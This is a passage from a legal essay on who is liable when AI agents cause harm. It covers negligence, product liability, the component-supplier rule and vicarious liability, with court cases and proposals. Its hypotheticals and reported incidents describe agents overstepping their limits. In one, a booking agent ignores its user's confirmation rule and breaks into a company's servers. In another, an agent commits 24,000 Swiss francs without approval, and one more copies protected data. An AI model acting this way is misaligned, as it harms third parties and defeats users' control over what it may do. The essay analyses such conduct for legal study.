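This is a strong argument against strict liability for misuse, but it is much weaker in Alice's case, because nobody misused her assistant and the public gains little from an agent that will break into servers. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drawn strict liability rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objections, but he still prefers to deal with malfunctions under negligence law by making fault easier to prove.

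Ramakrishnan also points out that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour, because looking may produce evidence for a future claimant. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, but a company under financial pressure might not. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose harm, or fail to hire independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough and concludes that regulators must also be able to check developers' work before harm occurs.

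### Inferring fault from the event

American courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, she doesn't have to explain how it got loose. One version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is rarely true when several firms made the agent. Another applies when accidents of this type ordinarily happen because a class of actors that includes the defendant was negligent.

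Ramakrishnan would build on this with a *behavioural malfunction doctrine*, under which a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The test might be whether the behaviour would have been a crime or intentional wrong if a human had done it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken care.

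The doctrine would save claimants money and help them cope with a shortage of experts. Many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares in those companies, while independent testers rely on the same companies for access to the models. Z could use the break-in itself as evidence of carelessness, but it would still have to prove that the carelessness caused its loss.

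The more carelessness raises the rate of malfunction, the stronger the inference from malfunction to carelessness. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, all developers have the same number of agents in use, and a careless developer's agents break into servers ten times as often as a careful developer's. The chance that a given break-in came from a careless developer is then about 53%. If carelessness only doubles the rate, the chance is about 18%. If the Singapore group is right that careful firms can't yet prevent such behaviour, letting juries infer fault from it would make negligence work more like strict liability. This would help victims but weaken the incentive to be careful.

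### What the logs can settle

Many disputes will depend on records of what the user asked and what the agent did. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use these logs to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. The court would examine the harmful step instead of labelling the whole incident.

| Question about the harmful step | Likely answer in Alice's case |
|---|---|
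| Had a human set an overall goal? | Yes, booking the class |
| Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act as a means to an end? | Yes, the agent wanted the document for the booking |
| Was the act within the agent's declared scope and permissions? | No |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as harming a third party, without confirmation? | Yes |

If a person controls every step, Yao treats the AI as a tool and applies the ordinary rules on defects and warnings. If the agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, which he calls *autonomous drift*, he would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. In the break-in, the agent was still trying to book the class, so it is a third kind of case, *collaborative planning*, in which the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

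His main example of such planning is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for how the contractor does the job. Responsibility would fall on the firms that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. The user might share fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to pay.

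The same reasoning would usually protect Alice and suggest that Y is liable. But an agent, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued, so the comparison is better at explaining why Alice shouldn't pay than who should. Yao often refers only to "the developer", which leaves largely unsettled how liability should be divided between Y and the model developer.

Yao's *Reasonable Agent* standard would change the test for breach more than the other elements of negligence. It would require firms to provide confirmation before high-risk acts, honest signals of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that reveal tampering. Judges could check for these features without deciding whether a model was well trained, and agent builders would know what to spend money on.

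The break-in also exposes a weakness in the standard. Alice had required confirmation, but the agent went ahead without it. A confirmation step that relies on the model to stop itself would have failed the same way. Separate software could enforce the rule, but it might have trouble telling an attack from ordinary clicks and typing. Yao also acknowledges that users may come to approve everything out of habit, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

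Yao's rule on missing records is easier to adopt. It would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, or require the firm that controls the logs to disprove the claim. Courts already have similar powers when a party destroys evidence. That firm is often the likely defendant and may otherwise benefit from keeping poor logs, so the rule would give builders and deployers a reason to keep good ones.

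### Several agents from several suppliers

Suppose Alice's assistant had passed the booking to another company's agent, which then asked a third company's agent to fetch the document. If the last agent broke into Z's servers, its supplier could blame the instructions the agent received, and Y could say it had never heard of that supplier. Srinivasan points out in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that one agent can select another while the task is running, so it may be that no human chose this combination of agents.

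AB 316 would stop each of these companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it has no rule for dividing the loss among them, and each could still blame the others. Z would also need a record of what passed between the agents, which most such systems don't keep. Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because even a perfect log is of little use if the agents in it can't be traced to a company.

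Handoff logs would show which agent entered the server, but they might not show whose carelessness led to the harm. The last agent might have behaved safely if the first had passed on Alice's instruction to ask before doing anything risky. Srinivasan suggests several ways to allocate the loss, including joint and several liability and a presumption that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. In Alice's case that company would be Y, which she could at least identify. The presumption would give Y a reason to restrict which outside agents its assistant may call, and to demand logs and a promise of reimbursement from those agents' suppliers.

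## Product liability: when a model or an agent counts as a defective product

A victim who can't prove that a firm was careless may still be able to prove that it sold a defective product. Under American law, the victim must show that a business supplied a product, that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the loss is of a kind product liability law covers. In Alice's case, Z could prove the first three points and still recover little, because its loss is mostly financial.

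Every business in the supply chain can be liable, including a shop that only resold the product. The victim doesn't have to be a customer. California's highest court extended this protection to bystanders in 1969. The rules differ between states, but many courts rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

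### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property, so a model that answers requests over the internet does not fit the definition easily. Courts have increasingly treated software as a product, though not consistently. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that classed Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and two California rulings on social media from 2023. In the California cases, a federal judge allowed product claims over particular design features, while a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

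The first major ruling on a chatbot came from Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict product liability does not cover software because software is not a tangible good.

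The court rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. It allowed product claims about the design of the app, but not about the ideas or expression in its conversations, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit.

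The question has since come up in suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of them in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expect them to join the same proceeding.

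OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether a language model is a product. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly includes software, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill before Congress, would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

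These private suits concern what chatbots told people, and only part of their reasoning applies to agents. OpenAI's Florida defence is that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information, but an agent that enters a server itself does more than supply information. Causation is also simpler with an agent, because no human decision comes between its act and the harm. But the chatbot suits mostly involve death or psychological injury, whereas agents more often cause financial loss. And since OpenAI both trains and sells ChatGPT, the suits against it will offer little guidance on how to divide liability between a model developer and a separate agent builder.

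Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and a state can pursue that charge without showing that a product was defective. The complaints also mention rogue agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

### Three kinds of defect

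| Kind of defect | What the claimant must show | Possible example in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | A corrupted installation leaves one customer's agent without its approval step |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger that every copy shares | The agent can open any website, although a cheap filter could restrict it to those its task requires |
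| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable danger | The supplier knows that the agent sometimes ignores approval limits and doesn't tell customers |

Courts are likely to treat most misbehaviour by agents as a question of design, not as a manufacturing defect. Claimants would prefer to allege a manufacturing defect, because liability for those is truly strict. Z, for example, could argue that nobody intended Alice's assistant to break into servers, so the break-in was a departure from the design. That argument will probably fail, because every customer receives the same model and the tendency to break in is part of what the developer meant to ship, even if the developer didn't know about it.

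Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the main evidence is usually a safer alternative that the maker could reasonably have used. Suppose Y could have added a filter that blocks websites unrelated to the user's task. The filter costs $3 per user each year, including the value of errands it wrongly blocks, and cuts expected harm from $10 to $4. It prevents $6 of harm for $3, so the design is defective without it. If the filter wrongly blocked so many errands that its cost rose to $8, the design would not be defective for leaving it out.

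A court deciding whether Y was negligent would compare the same figures, so design liability is close to negligence, although lawyers often call all product liability strict. Under either rule, once Y has installed the filter, victims bear the remaining $4 of expected harm and Y has no reason to limit the number of tasks its agents perform.

The two claims can still produce different results. In a California product liability claim, once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help Z considerably, because the model developer and Y hold most of the evidence. Y could also be liable for a defective model even if it had no practical way of discovering the defect, though that would be a good defence in negligence.

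Ramakrishnan objects that the alternative-design test focuses a jury on the finished product rather than on how the developer made and supervised it. An agent's standing instructions are clearly part of its design, and a jury can compare them with better ones. A model's trained parameters are harder to assess this way because developers find them by automated trial and error. If the developer's failing was too little testing, asking the jury about an alternative design addresses that failing only indirectly. The test fits even worse if the model was sound but employees failed to notice that someone was misusing it.

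Some states use the *consumer-expectations test* instead of the risk-utility test or alongside it. Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alice surely didn't expect a booking assistant to attack a cloud company, although Y will say that its warning about unexpected actions should have lowered her expectations. The test is less reliable for third parties like Z, who have no particular expectations about the product. Ramakrishnan cites a suit by bombing victims against the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the attack. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

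The defect must also have caused the loss, which raises the same difficulties as in negligence. In warning cases, courts often make causation easier to prove by presuming that the user would have followed an adequate warning. That presumption helps little in Alice's case, because she had already told the agent to ask before taking risky steps.

### The component-supplier rule

Section 5 of the Restatement answers the question left open in *MacPherson*, whether a component's maker is liable to the victim. It is the most important American rule for dividing liability between a model developer and an agent builder. A supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

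- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise only the firms that made and sold the finished product are liable. California applies essentially the same rule (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*), and the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). But Fischer (2002), a law professor at the University of Missouri, found that cases applying the rule often appear confused and contradictory. For example, courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable, but a supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable.

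Whether a model resembles the contaminated beans depends on what went wrong. The ability to find weaknesses in a server isn't a defect, because security staff need it to protect their own systems. A tendency to exploit those weaknesses without being asked is much harder to defend, because almost nobody has a use for it. If the model in Alice's assistant had that tendency, and better training available at the time would have reduced it, the model itself was probably defective. Z could then claim from both the model developer and Y.

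The developer has a better defence when the danger comes from how the model is combined with the rest of the agent. Suppose a model deletes files only when its instructions are ambiguous, and the developer's documentation instructs builders to require human approval for deletions. A builder gives the model full access to customers' databases without an approval step, and it erases one. The agent is defective, but the model may not be, since it could still be suitable for drafting letters or working on copies of the data. If the model is not defective, the developer is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the model into the agent.

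Under a comment to section 5, a supplier substantially participates if, for example, the product's maker invites it to design a component specifically for that product, or if the supplier plays a substantial role in choosing which component to use. Building a component to the buyer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is technical advice on its own.

*Garcia* is the main case so far to apply the rule to a language model. Google said it neither made nor distributed the Character.AI app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, where the app's founders used to work, and that Google supplied the computing infrastructure the app depended on. According to Winston & Strawn, the court held that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google liable as a component manufacturer that had substantially participated in integrating its models into the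 app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating any component of the app.

If supplying infrastructure and underlying technology were enough alone, nearly every developer that hosts a model for other firms would be a substantial participant, and the exception would leave little of the rule. *Garcia* probably doesn't go that far, because Google's alleged connection with the app was unusually close. Google also agreed a $2.7 billion deal in 2024 to license Character Technologies' model and rehired the founders.

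### Hosted, fine-tuned and open-weight models

Most builders rent access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. If sued, the developer may argue that this access is a service, not a product, a question courts have yet to settle. Even if the access counts as a product, a developer that offers every customer the same access and instructions has probably not taken part in designing any particular agent. Its position changes if it sends engineers to decide which tools the agent should have and when a human must approve an action.

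A hosted model also differs from a component such as a wheel because its supplier continues to operate it. A developer might see one customer's agent repeatedly attacking websites and do nothing. Under the component rule, that inaction wouldn't count as participating in the agent's design, so a claim for negligent monitoring would fit the facts better.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the developer fine-tunes the model for one builder's agent and helps decide how that agent should behave, the model comes close to the Restatement's example of a purpose-made component. If the builder fine-tunes the model, the builder becomes responsible for what it changed, but the developer may still be liable.

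Under the New Mexico jury instruction in NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, a substantial change relieves the supplier of liability only if the change was a cause of the harm. If an agent builder fine-tuned a model that later broke into a server, testers could compare the fine-tuned version with the original to see whether the fine-tuning was a cause. Suppose the fine-tuned version breaks into servers in 40 of 1,000 runs. If the original did so in 38, the builder's changes made almost no difference and the developer could still be liable. If the original did so in only 2, the fine-tuning probably caused the break-in.

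With an open-weight model, a victim must first show that the developer distributed it commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks that a victim could argue this when a company gives a model away to promote its other business, but that a release without any commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability. Courts could extend the law to cover such releases, but the same reasoning might make a hobbyist liable for putting the model into a free app.

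Later changes are also more likely with an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads it can train away its safeguards, and the developer will say it supplied a different product. A claimant could answer that such changes were foreseeable and that a safer design would have made the safeguards harder to remove. But the claimant also has to show which model caused the harm. A developer that hosts its model has logs that might prove this, while one that publishes the weights may have no record of the incident. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can therefore reward the riskier form of release. He thinks strict liability makes the problem worse, because under negligence the decision to publish a dangerous model can itself count as carelessness.

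Hugging Face could hardly have relied on product liability after the July break-in, because OpenAI was testing its own models and had not supplied those agents to anyone.

### Warnings and updates

A supplier of a sound component generally has no duty to warn about dangers in the finished product, as an article published by The Florida Bar explains. If the component is itself dangerous, the supplier may still be able to rely on an expert buyer to warn users. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's highest court said that a supplier may do this if its reliance is reasonable and the buyer either has been adequately warned or knows, or should know, of the specific danger.

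Y is an expert at building agents, but it may not know about this particular danger. If the model developer's tests had shown that the model breaks into servers when it can't open a file, Y could not have learned that from general experience, so the developer would have to tell it. This gives developers a reason to disclose specific test results. But Z could not have acted on a warning given to Y or Alice, so for third parties like Z, the agent's design matters much more than the warnings.

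Courts normally judge a product as it was when the seller supplied it, and California juries consider whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture. But a hosted model may change every few weeks. Courts should treat each update as a newly supplied version, so that a developer that introduces a dangerous tendency in March can't defend itself by showing that the version it sold in January was safe. If Y had tested only the January version, it would still be liable to the victim for a defective agent, but would have a good claim against the developer for contribution.

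A developer may also discover a danger it could not have known about when it released the model. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn after sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends partly on whether it can identify and reach the people at risk. The developer of a hosted model can email every customer, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has copies. Sellers generally don't have to recall or repair products unless a statute or regulator requires it. That rule makes less sense for software that the seller can correct overnight than for physical products, which are harder to fix after sale.

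### Which of Z's losses count

Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the defective product itself. Under the *economic loss rule*, a claimant can recover financial losses only if they follow from such harm. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered ships with faulty turbines sued the manufacturer for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected their product liability claims because the defects damaged only the turbines, and commercial buyers can protect themselves by contract.

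That reasoning doesn't suit Z, which had no opportunity to negotiate with Y or the model developer. But courts also limit strangers' claims for financial loss because one accident can affect a great many people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses claim in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. An agent that takes down a cloud provider could likewise interrupt thousands of businesses that depend on that provider.

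Suppose the break-in costs Z $200,000, made up of $60,000 for investigators and $140,000 in refunds and lost sales while its service is down. If the agent only opened files and overloaded the servers for a few hours, Z will probably recover nothing under product liability. If the agent had physically damaged a server, Z could claim for the repair and for the financial losses the damage caused.

It is unclear whether an agent causes property damage when it erases data without harming the equipment. Courts have disagreed on this question, mainly in disputes over insurance policies. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that physical damage included the loss of a computer's data and functions. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both decisions depended on the wording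 of the policies, so neither settles what a third party could claim from an agent's supplier. If a court did treat data as property, Z might recover the sales it lost because of the erasure.

The people whose data leaked have weaker claims because their files still exist, and the thieves took money from their accounts but did not damage their property. They would have to rely on negligence, where claims for pure economic loss are also difficult, or on data protection statutes.

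### The exposed party

The agent builder is the most exposed to product liability claims for injuries and property damage. It sells the finished product, so it is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own choice of tools and permissions. This gives it good reason to test models before choosing one and to restrict what its agents can do. The builder can seek contribution from the model developer if it can prove that the defect was in the model. A deployer that uses an agent only in its own business isn't a seller, so it usually faces only negligence claims. A deployer that offers agents to its own customers may count as a distributor.

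The model developer is liable for defects in the model, but it can avoid liability for other defects in the agent by not helping to integrate the model. Hodgson Russ, a law firm, says suppliers of off-the-shelf components often escape liability if they aren't substantially involved in designing the final product. This is a poor incentive because it discourages developers from helping agent builders, even though the developer often knows most about how its model fails.

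Suppose a builder expects to pay $50,000 in damages for accidents involving its agent. The developer could reduce this to $30,000 by spending $5,000 to help design the agent's approval steps, but would then be liable for half of the remaining damages. Helping would cost the developer $20,000 in all, compared with nothing if it stayed away. The builder would gain $35,000, so the two firms should be able to agree on a fee or an indemnity that makes helping worthwhile for the developer. But an indemnity from a start-up with little money may not persuade the developer, and such start-ups are often the builders that most need the help.

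A developer that sells its own agent, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, also makes the finished product, so it can't use the component rule to avoid liability. The rule may therefore encourage developers to leave the riskiest uses to small builders that can't pay for the harm.

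## Vicarious liability: treating the agent's act as the act of the firm that uses it

A deployer that uses an agent only in its own business largely escapes product liability, and it is liable in negligence only if it was careless. Giving the same work to a person would often expose it to more liability, because a firm whose clerk carelessly destroys a supplier's equipment usually has to pay, however well it chose and supervised the clerk. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Liability* (2026), argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that replacing the clerk with software does not change the firm's liability.

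### How an employer comes to pay

American lawyers call an employer's liability for its employees' torts *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". The victim must show that the wrongdoer was an employee, that they committed a tort, and that the tort was closely enough connected with the job.

The usual justifications for vicarious liability are control, benefit and ability to pay. An employer decides who does the work and how, keeps the profit, and usually has more money or insurance than the employee. These reasons apply fairly well to a business that deploys an agent, but poorly to Alice, because she had little control over her booking assistant and stood to gain only a place in a class.

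Schneier adds that excusing firms for their software's mistakes would reward them for replacing people. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 a year and causes $1,000 of expected harm, which the employer pays for. An agent would do the same work for $45,000 but cause $10,000 of expected harm. If the firm also had to pay for the agent's harm, it would keep the clerk, who would cost it $51,000 in total, compared with $55,000 for the agent. If it owed nothing for the agent's harm, it would switch and save $6,000, while the total cost to society would rise by $4,000.

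Employers generally aren't liable for harm caused by independent contractors. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on agents, an employee is an agent whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A householder tells a plumber which tap leaks but not how to fix it, so she usually isn't liable if he floods the flat below.

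Employers also aren't liable for acts outside the job, such as a private trip in the company van. But an employee who disobeys orders may still be doing the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who had blocked a rival's bus, although the company had forbidden this in writing.

If one firm lends a worker to another, a court has to decide which firm is the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a Liverpool harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured a man. The stevedores had told the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, although the hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' employee.

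### An employee that owes no duties

The connection with the job is the easiest element to apply to software. Alice's agent broke into Z's servers to get the document it needed for the booking she had asked for. It ignored her instruction to ask before taking risky steps, but the bus driver also ignored his instructions. American courts often ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer at least in part, and a court may be able to tell from an agent's logs which goal its actions served. An agent following instructions planted by an outsider is harder to classify, because it is doing the outsider's work.

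It is more doubtful that an AI agent resembles an employee. A deployer can set its permissions, read its logs and switch it off at any time, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. But the deployer can't inspect how the model reaches a decision. The legal scholar Kirin Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, addresses the same problem in hiring software by arguing that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. That argument is better at showing that someone is a legal agent than that they are an employee because, as Chang acknowledges, some federal courts require a much more intrusive right of control for an employee.

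The most serious obstacle to vicarious liability is that it requires the agent to have committed a tort. Suppose Company Y had employed a human assistant for Alice, and he had broken into Z's servers to get the same document for the same booking. Z would have a claim against him and could plausibly collect from Y. Z has no such claim against a software assistant. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that only persons owe legal duties, an AI agent is not a person, and an employer is vicariously liable only for an employee who has broken a duty. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't make the AI's act a tort.

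### Who the principal is

The *principal* is the person for whom an agent acts. A human employee's contract and payslip usually show who the principal is, but an AI agent has at least four possible principals.

| Candidate | Reason to treat it as the principal | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task and wants the result | May be a consumer with little control and little money |
| Deployer | Chooses the work, sets the permissions and earns the profit | Often rents the agent and can't see how it decides; a consumer service may have no deployer |
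| Agent builder | Writes the standing instructions and often runs the agent | Doesn't choose the tasks |
| Model developer | Shapes how the model makes decisions | Doesn't know what a given copy is doing |

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people without making the system a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they think the conduct might be attributed to developers, deployers, integrators or users. That list does not narrow down who might be liable.

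The crane case supports holding the builder liable. A deployer, like the stevedores, says what it wants done, while the builder and the developer determine how the agent does it. The argument for holding the deployer liable is stronger if it writes detailed instructions and approves individual steps. English law also allows two firms to be liable for the same worker's act. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate working under two firms' supervision flooded a factory, and the Court of Appeal held both firms liable in equal shares because each had been entitled to stop him.

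Joint liability of this kind would help victims of AI agents, who could claim from either the deployer or the builder. But if the two firms split the loss equally, each bears only half and may not find the loss worth preventing.

Agency law has other ways to connect an act with a principal, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit applies to AI. A user gives an agent *actual authority* by command, through permission settings, or by repeatedly letting it do a kind of task. *Apparent authority* arises when a business leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. Under *ratification*, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may become responsible for it.

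These rules work best for contracts. A shop that accepts an order from a customer's agent can argue that it relied on the agent's apparent authority, but Z did not rely on any such authority. Ratification might help Z if Alice learned of the break-in and still kept the place in the class. Holding Alice liable would put a cloud company's loss on a consumer who had done very little, and Z would probably prefer a defendant with more money.

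### Objective standards and the employer analogy

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that rules requiring intention might excuse everyone who uses AI, because the software has none. They would have the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people and companies behind it to an objective standard of conduct. That standard could be negligence, strict liability or the very high level of care that an adviser or trustee owes a client. They argue that, in general, nobody should owe less care because an AI has replaced a human.

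If a break-in was foreseeable, the presumption could help Z by letting Z treat the intrusion as deliberate. Courts are generally more willing to compensate financial loss when the wrong was intentional. Courts would also not have to decide whether a language model can want anything.

But Ayres and Balkin leave the choice of standard largely to existing law. If that standard is negligence and everyone was careful, Z still recovers nothing, even though Y might well have had to pay if a human assistant had committed the break-in. When several firms produce one model, each firm's duty depends on its role. That is sensible, but it brings back the disputes over what each firm should have done.

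Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) draws a more direct analogy with employer liability (*respondeat superior*). Lior treats the AI system as the agent and the person or company behind it as the principal, who is strictly liable for harm the system causes. Victims would be compensated even when nobody was careless.

An employer is normally vicariously liable only if its employee committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit one because software owes no legal duties. A court could still require the agent's act to be wrongful, but it would need a standard for judging that act. Or it could drop the requirement and make the firm using the agent pay for any harm the agent causes. The comparison with employees would then do little to justify liability, because an employer doesn't pay for every accident its staff cause. If a delivery driver faints at the wheel without warning, for example,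 his employer probably owes nothing.

### Giving the agent duties of its own

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be designed to obey the law. This requires law that applies to agents, so they propose making agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. An agent that broke into a server would then itself break the law, and its principal could be liable for that breach, as an employer can be for an employee's.

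LawAI's essay compares this with a simpler approach, which asks whether the act would have been illegal if a human had done it. Ramakrishnan's proposal for inferring negligence from an AI's malfunction uses such a test. LawAI sees three weaknesses in the simpler approach. First, agents will increasingly do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and juries will struggle to imagine a human doing the same. Second, legislatures may want rules that apply only to AI, which no human could break. Third, employer liability would need a further change in the law, because an act that is only hypothetically wrongful is not a tort.

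That last change would be small, however. A legislature could provide that a deployer is liable for an agent's act whenever it would have been liable for the same act by an employee. LawAI accepts that the simpler approach could work this way. The comparison with a human is easy for the break-in at Z, but difficult when the question is one of care, for example whether an agent that checked 10,000 invoices in a minute should have noticed a forged one. Giving the agent an actual duty of care wouldn't remove that difficulty, since somebody would still have to decide what reasonable care means for software.

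An agent with duties also has no money, so the law must still find a person to pay. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling agents. Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask for personhood, but the objection affects their proposal too. If Hugging Face couldn't discover whose agents had entered its systems, imposing a duty on the agents would not have helped it identify whom to sue.

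### Reading human fault from the agent's behaviour

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law treated enslaved people, who were not legal persons but could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered. He was liable for other deals only if they related to managing the fund, and only up to its value. This rule concerned people who had agreed to trade. It is a weaker precedent for a deployer that might want its liability capped at its agent's budget, because an agent with $200 to spend can easily do $200,000 of damage to a stranger.

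Mukherjee and Chang would use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without reviving that rule or making AI a legal person. They would treat its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They would then use a causal diagram to connect all three to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users whose choices produced them.

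Mukherjee and Chang open with the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy protected data on a large scale. None of the agents can be sued, and the user asked for something lawful. Under copyright law, vicarious liability requires a right and ability to supervise the copying, which the user arguably lacked. Mukherjee and Chang would look at how the system was built to find out who should have prevented the copying.

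In Alice's case, the method would draw attention to the assistant's ability to reach Z's servers without her approval. That ability is evidence against Y, and perhaps against the model developer if the model was known to work around obstacles. But an agent may pursue a goal by means that none of these people chose or expected, so its apparent intent is poor evidence of theirs. If they all took reasonable care, the diagram would show no fault. The proposal could make negligence easier to prove, but unlike employer liability, it would not make a careful firm pay.

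### Rulings that hold the firm directly responsible

Courts have sometimes reached a result much like employer liability without treating the software as an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's actual policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay and tried to blame the chatbot. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

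The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline was therefore liable for its own negligence, and Moffatt didn't have to show that the chatbot had committed a tort. The decision helps Z much less, because Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the chatbot's answer, while Z had no dealings with Y. It also doesn't bind other courts.

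A Munich regional court used similar reasoning on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the company's argument that users should check them. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) explains that ordinary search results are different because they only display or link to what others have published.

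The temporary injunction in LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) only bars Google from repeating particular false claims, such as that one publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. It awards no damages, and Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management. Because Google trains the model, builds the search feature and offers it to the public, the court did not need to divide responsibility among firms.

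An American case deals more directly with agents that act. Perplexity's Comet agent logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law, because Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. By June the case was before a federal appeals court.

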